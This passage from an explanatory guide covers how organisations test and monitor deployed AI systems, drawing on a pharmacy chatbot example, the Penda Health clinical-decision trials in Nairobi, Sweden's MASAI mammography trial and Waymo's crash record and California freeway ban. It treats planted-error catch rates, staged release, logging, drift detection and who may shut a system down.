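The evidence is weakest for the conclusion that total harm can rise. Dell'Acqua's perfect AI produced the best decisions by far. The paradox is also limited, because the errors that get through can never outnumber the errors the system makes. Li, Yi and Chen worry about systems that are wrong only 0.1% or 0.2% of the time. After checking, 2% of the replies from the pharmacy's first chatbot were still bad. A chatbot that was wrong 0.2% of the time would send out a tenth as many bad replies, even if the pharmacist approved every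 draft unread. Customers would be worse off only if each remaining error did more than ten times as much harm, or if the pharmacy began to use the chatbot for many more questions or riskier ones. The paradox is therefore a danger mainly for moderate improvements, such as cutting the error rate from 10% to 5%.

Doctors in the trial with ChatGPT-5.1 did better when they were given the benchmark score along with case-by-case ratings. This is some evidence against the claim that accuracy figures mislead, but a trial with the score alone would be a fairer test.

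An organization can test whether greater accuracy helps its own staff by randomly assigning them to a more accurate or a less accurate version of the system and planting the same errors in both. If staff let through fewer errors with the more accurate version, after allowing for how often each version is wrong, then the added accuracy helped for that use, even if staff also trusted the system more.

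### Planting errors

To measure a catch rate, the evaluator needs outputs known to be wrong. The best source for the pharmacy is the chatbot's own bad draft replies from earlier tests, because invented errors tend to be easier to spot. The software mixes these drafts into the pharmacist's normal queue, along with some that a second pharmacist has confirmed are right. It must hold back every planted draft after the pharmacist's decision, so none can reach a customer.

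After a few weeks, the record might look like this:

| Draft | Number | Approved | Corrected or rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be wrong | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Known to be right | 300 | 288 | 12 |

The catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about eight points. A wrong draft counts as caught only if the planted error is gone, since a pharmacist may tidy the wording and leave the wrong dose unchanged. The second row matters too, because a pharmacist who rejected every draft would catch every error but save no time. Someone should also read the 12 changed drafts to separate harmless rewordings from corrections that introduced a mistake.

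A pharmacist may miss an error because they relied too much on the draft or because they wouldn't have known the answer anyway. To tell these causes apart, the evaluator can give the same enquiries, without drafts, to other pharmacists. If 95% of them answer correctly but only 80% of pharmacists with a wrong draft catch the error, the draft probably explains most of the difference.

The software should record how long each check takes and whether the pharmacist opened the leaflet. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists studies by whether they measure doubting an answer, checking it or relying on it. The distinction matters because a pharmacist can doubt a draft and still approve it unchecked. Slow checks also use up much of the time that drafts save. If writing a reply takes six minutes, checking a draft takes four and one draft in ten has to be rewritten, the average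 reply still takes 4.6 minutes.

The evaluator should repeat the measurement after about one month and again after three, because a pharmacist who has approved thousands of good drafts may read the next one less carefully. By the formula for the size of a user trial, detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% takes about 84 planted errors per measurement. If the rate falls, the organization may be as much the cause as the pharmacist. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* mentions a March 2026 paper in which service workers skipped checks mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

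The method's main weakness is that people who expect planted errors look harder, so the measured catch rate will probably be too high. Half of the cases in the Pakistani trial contained planted errors, and staff who saw that many would soon become suspicious. A pharmacy should plant few enough that the overall error rate stays close to the chatbot's normal rate. It should tell staff that such tests take place, but not when. The planted errors also need to vary, because if they were all wrong doses, staff would learn to check only the doses.

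An audit of ordinary work shows how much the pharmacist's expectations distorted the test result. A second pharmacist rereads 300 randomly chosen replies that were sent, without knowing who approved them. If 10% of drafts are bad and the catch rate is 80%, about six of the 300 should be bad, though chance could make it two or eleven. If the audit finds 15, the first pharmacist is probably catching only about half of the errors when no test is under way.

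## Trying the system in live use and watching it afterwards

Tests with recruited customers and planted errors take place under arranged conditions. In daily use, the software may slow down at busy times, pharmacists may check drafts while serving at the counter, and customers may ask questions that the operational profile doesn't cover. An organization that releases the system in stages can find such problems while they affect few people.

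### Stages of release

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The system processes real cases, but nobody acts on its outputs | How often it would fail or raise an alert on the real mix of cases | How people react to the outputs |
| Limited release | A few staff, customers or sites use it | Slow software, confusing screens, frequent failures | Rare failures, and whether the system helps |
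| Comparison | Some people or sites use it and similar ones don't | Whether it changes decisions or outcomes | Rare harms, and effects that appear after the study ends |
| Monitoring | Everyone uses it, and reviewers check some of the outputs | New failures, and changes in users or cases | What would have happened without the system |

Silent running suits alerts, and hospitals around Boston tested the revised sepsis alert this way. This method works less well for chatbots. The pharmacy could have its chatbot silently answer each customer's first message while a pharmacist sends the real reply, but the customer's second message would respond to the pharmacist, so the pharmacy couldn't test how the chatbot handles the rest of a conversation.

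A limited release exposes common faults well but measures rare ones poorly. California requires makers of self-driving cars to test with a safety driver and then without one before they apply to deploy (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). For ordinary cars, each phase takes 50,000 miles. Human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles in the cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates. At that rate, a self-driving car would have an 83% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A car with five times that crash rate would still have a 39% chance.

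### An assistant in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Its AI Consult tool sends a clinician's notes to GPT-4o at each step of a visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must open a red alert, but they can overrule it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic and ran it for the others without showing them its output.

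In the first month, responses arrived too late to be useful when many clinicians used the tool at once, a problem that earlier testing had missed. Engineers reworked the software to bring the average wait under three seconds. Penda also tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning that the last signal in at least one category was still red. At the start the figure was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly acting on them.

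Penda then had respected colleagues at each clinic explain the tool and managers show each clinician how their left-in-red rate compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of visits for errors. The absolute rates below are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues published.

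| Errors in | Visits with an error, without the tool | With the tool, after coaching began | Relative reduction | Relative reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

The first-month reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors could be due to chance. The model was the same throughout, so the later gains suggest that a system's benefit depends heavily on whether people act on its advice. The comparison between the two periods is uncertain, though, because Penda also adjusted the tool's instructions and speed during the first month, and the margins of error for the two periods overlap.

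The physicians graded the clinicians' notes, which the tool had also influenced. By the end, clinicians with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit and those without it about 490, so some care may have looked better only because the notes were fuller. When GPT-4.1 did the grading, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%, which may mean that the tool had taught clinicians to write notes that a language model grades more favorably. Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

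Patients whose clinicians had the tool did not clearly fare better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer.

### The same tool in a randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, researchers began a trial that measured patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,347 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each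 reported event without knowing the patient's group, and a third decided if they could not agree.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool while the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the groups saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics. At one clinic, the control group saw 585 patients and the AI group saw 90.

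Agweyu and colleagues estimate about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but they planned their trial to detect a larger drop, from 2% to 1%. The formula for sizing a user trial gives about 33,000 patients to confirm a drop from 2% to 1.5%, with the same allowance they made for similarities among patients of the same officer. The result is therefore compatible with either a modest benefit or none.

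The tool did improve treatment plans. The odds that the physicians would call a plan appropriate were 1.7 times as high in the AI group. One possible reason the better plans didn't show up as better health is that nearly 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, which left little room to improve. Another is that some benefits take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her catch a possible congenital heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. Missing the defect might not have caused a treatment failure within two weeks.

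Officers also ignored much of the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and not at all in 23%, and the physicians thought the officers' response was unjustified in 72%. The trial offered no coaching or incentives. Coaching might have increased the effect, but nobody has tested that by coaching a randomly chosen half of the officers. Some control officers had also probably used the tool in the earlier study, and anything they had learned from it would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

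### Breast screening in Sweden

Researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists (HealthDay, 2026). In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them, as Lund University explains.

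*AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) reports that in the AI group, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening found 29% more cancers. According to epocrates, specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra cancers were found without more false alarms.

Finding more cancers does not prove that women benefit, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76, or roughly 82 cases against 93. Kohli describes this as a 12% reduction, but a gap of 11 cases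 could easily be due to chance. The researchers set out to show only that the AI group would not do worse by more than a margin they had fixed beforehand, and they succeeded.

Double reading caught 73.8% of the cancers found at screening or diagnosed later. Together, these figures imply that double reading found about 260 cancers and screening with AI found about 340. Screening with AI therefore found about 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer were diagnosed in the following two years. The rest of the additional cancers might have appeared later still or never have mattered, and two years of follow-up can't show which. ecancer reports that women in the AI group were less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced cancers in that period, which suggests that at least some of the cancers found early were important.

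The best-supported gain is the time radiologists saved, with no sign of lost quality. The software could save this time without replacing a radiologist, as long as it was accurate enough to pick out the mammograms that needed a second look. MASAI also had a single disease and an obvious outcome to count, whereas AI Consult covers everything from rashes to chest pain. Agweyu and colleagues say it is still unclear which outcome is right for such a general tool.

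### Waymo's crash rate and the freeway ban

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their injury crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
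| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The human figures come from police reports. Waymo scaled these figures up because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes, but the overall reduction would still be about 74% without that adjustment. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles up to 2024 and counted all crashes serious enough to report to police. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the study found an overall reduction of 68%, though Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than human drivers'.

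Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025, at first to only some of its riders. At the launch, its staff told reporters that freeway collisions are more severe and that construction and police activity can differ on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's recall filing attributes this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards or failing to recognize the construction zone (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway rides at the end of July (SFist, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026).

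In November, three Waymo cars entered another construction closure, and one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways on November 11, calling the company's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions.

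The 82% and the ban are compatible because they concern different roads and events. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because the company says it has too few freeway miles to compare statistically. It also counts injuries, so a car that drives through a closure and hurts nobody does not raise the rate. The miles also come from many software releases, so a fault in the newest one has little effect on the rate.

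Even a comparison that included construction zones could hide them. Suppose one mile in 1,000 were in a closure, and Waymo's cars had ten times the human injury rate there. The overall rate would be

$$0.999 \times 0.67 + 0.001 \times 37.7 \approx 0.71$$

per million miles, which is still 81% below the human rate. The people working in the closure would face ten times the usual danger, and the headline figure would have moved by one point.

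California's decision seems reasonable, because the incursions came back after a fix and closures have many people on foot. But riders who switch to human-driven cars on freeways may be at greater risk, and there aren't yet enough freeway miles for a comparison.

### Logging and reviewing outputs

For each conversation, the pharmacy should record the customer's messages, the documents the search tool fetched, the exact versions of the model and instructions, the chatbot's draft, and what the pharmacist did with it. Complaints and follow-up calls should link to the same record. Penda's managers could see inputs, signals and final notes for more than 8,000 model calls a day, and without the final notes they couldn't have discovered that clinicians were ignoring alerts. These records are sensitive. Penda trained staff to keep names out of notes, but reviewers still found possible identifying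 details in about five of every 10,000 notes.

An easily measured indicator such as the left-in-red rate can help reviewers choose which visits to examine, provided that somebody checks it against expert judgement. At Penda, physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits whose final signal for diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. For the choice of tests, the colours did not help to identify errors, as the error rates were 29% for red, 33% for yellow and 31% for green. A third of the visits with a green signal for treatment still contained a treatment error.

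The pharmacy needs a random sample to estimate its failure rate and a targeted one to find dangerous replies. Suppose it handles 73,000 conversations a year, 73 of them contain a dangerous reply, and a pharmacist reads 50 random conversations a week. Over the year, the pharmacist would find only two or three of the 73. If 5% of conversations concern children, reading all of those as well would take about 20 minutes a day, and much of the danger is in those conversations. Results from the targeted sample shouldn't go into the average failure rate unless the evaluator reweights them.

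User ratings are a weak substitute. Penda's clinicians rated one in eight AI Consult responses and gave 95% of the rated ones a thumbs-up, although they left many red alerts unresolved. Reports of specific incidents are more useful. Any Penda staff member could file one, and the 12 reports from the ten-week study included two deaths.

### Noticing that users or cases have changed

A simple chart can show when the mix of requests has shifted. If 5% of the pharmacy's 1,400 weekly conversations normally concern children, the pharmacy should expect about 70 a week, with a standard deviation of about eight. The weekly count would rarely exceed 95 by chance, so a higher count would be a reason to find out whether a school has recommended the chatbot or a fever is going round. The same kind of chart works for message length, language, time of day and the share of drafts that pharmacists rewrite.

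Changes in the failure rate take longer to detect. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 85 reviewed replies, which is less than two weeks at 50 a week. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 480, which is nearly ten weeks. If that is too slow, the pharmacy has to review more replies or rely more on the targeted sample.

Some shifts have nothing to do with users. In the Penda study, the data field for the patient's main complaint went missing from April 10, and Korom and colleagues had to drop later visits from part of their analysis. A system that loses such an input may still produce fluent answers, so the pharmacy should count empty fields and failed searches every day.

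The tool can also change how its users work. Among Penda's clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits whose first signal was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it hardly changed among those who didn't. Korom and colleagues think the clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. They may also have been learning to write notes that avoided red signals. Physicians who see the patients as well as the notes could tell the difference.

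### When old evidence stops counting

Agweyu and colleagues name the exact release of GPT-4o they used and warn that their results describe that moment. A supplier can replace a model without changing the product's name, so the pharmacy's contract should fix the version or require notice of changes. How much to retest depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | The marked enquiries, the paired questions, repeated runs of critical requests, the test for severe failures, and a limited release |
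| New instructions or alert level | The marked enquiries and a silent run |
| New leaflets or search tool | Questions that depend on them |
| New group of customers or type of request | The operational profile, a user trial and a limited release |
| New checking procedure or new staff | The catch rate for planted errors |

Comparing two versions takes less work when the new one runs silently. The new version drafts a reply to each of 1,000 real enquiries alongside the old one, an AI judge picks out the pairs whose advice differs, and a pharmacist marks those pairs without knowing which version wrote which reply. Suppose 80 pairs differ, and the new version is better in 50 and worse in 30. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The pharmacist should look closely at the 30, because one dangerous reply could outweigh all the gains,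 and should read some of the pairs that the judge called equivalent. The comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

### Who may stop the system

In the Kenyan trial, an independent safety board reviewed events after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the trial. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee met the day after the seven cars entered closed lanes, and it restricted freeway driving, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. When the problem came back, the state stopped the cars.

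The pharmacy can apply the same idea on a small scale. Any pharmacist on duty should be able to switch off the chatbot, or one type of request, without asking anyone. Restarting it should need approval from someone whose targets don't depend on the chatbot's use. Before launch, the pharmacy should write down what would trigger a shutdown, for example one confirmed dangerous reply about a child's dose. It should also keep enough staff to answer enquiries without the chatbot. It is usually better to stop the system in one setting than everywhere, as California did when it left Waymo's cars on city streets.

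Restarting a system deserves more care than stopping it. Waymo's freeway software failed again about three months after the fix. Federal investigators are also examining why its cars kept passing stopped school buses, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of those violations came after Waymo said it had deployed a remedy. If a fault used to appear about once every two months, it takes roughly six months without it to show with 95% confidence that it has become rarer. An organization that can't wait that long can replay the recorded incidents, with variations, and have a person supervise the system in the setting where the fault occurred until there is enough evidence.

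### Costs, ethics and the speed of change

Running AI Consult cost about four cents per patient in the trial, but the trial also needed research assistants to obtain consent and telephone thousands of patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians to judge outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues decided against an extension after calculations showed that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. A smaller organization can introduce the system in one branch at a time, in random order, and compare those branches with the ones still waiting. With a dozen branches, this will detect only large effects.

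Withholding a tool from a control group is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether it helps. Silent running raises a harder problem, because the system may detect a danger without anyone seeing the alert. During Penda's first study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit to a clinician in the control group. AI Consult had produced several red alerts that called for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but it was running silently. Nobody can know whether the alerts would have saved the patient, and Penda did not know at the time whether the tool was reliable. An organization that runs a system silently should decide beforehand whether a person will promptly review its most serious alerts, even though such a review makes the comparison less clean. A trial can also put people at risk who did not choose to take part, such as the workers behind the cones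 in Waymo's case.

The strongest practical objection to trials is that models change faster than trials finish. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and its results appeared in 2026, when GPT-4o was already an old model. MASAI's first safety results came out in 2023 and its interval-cancer results in 2026. If evaluators required such a trial for every version, they would never approve a current one.

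Much of what these trials measured should still apply when the model is replaced, however. Officers who ignore GPT-4o's correct alerts may well ignore a better model's too, and a newer model can't improve a treatment plan if nobody changes the plan. Researchers can also write a trial's rules to allow new versions that pass a fixed set of tests, and record which version was used for each patient. After the trial, if the stakes allow it, the organization can keep a small random share of cases on the old arrangement for comparison. Sending one pharmacy enquiry in 20 straight to a pharmacist would give about 3,650 comparison cases a year, whichever version of the chatbot answered the rest.
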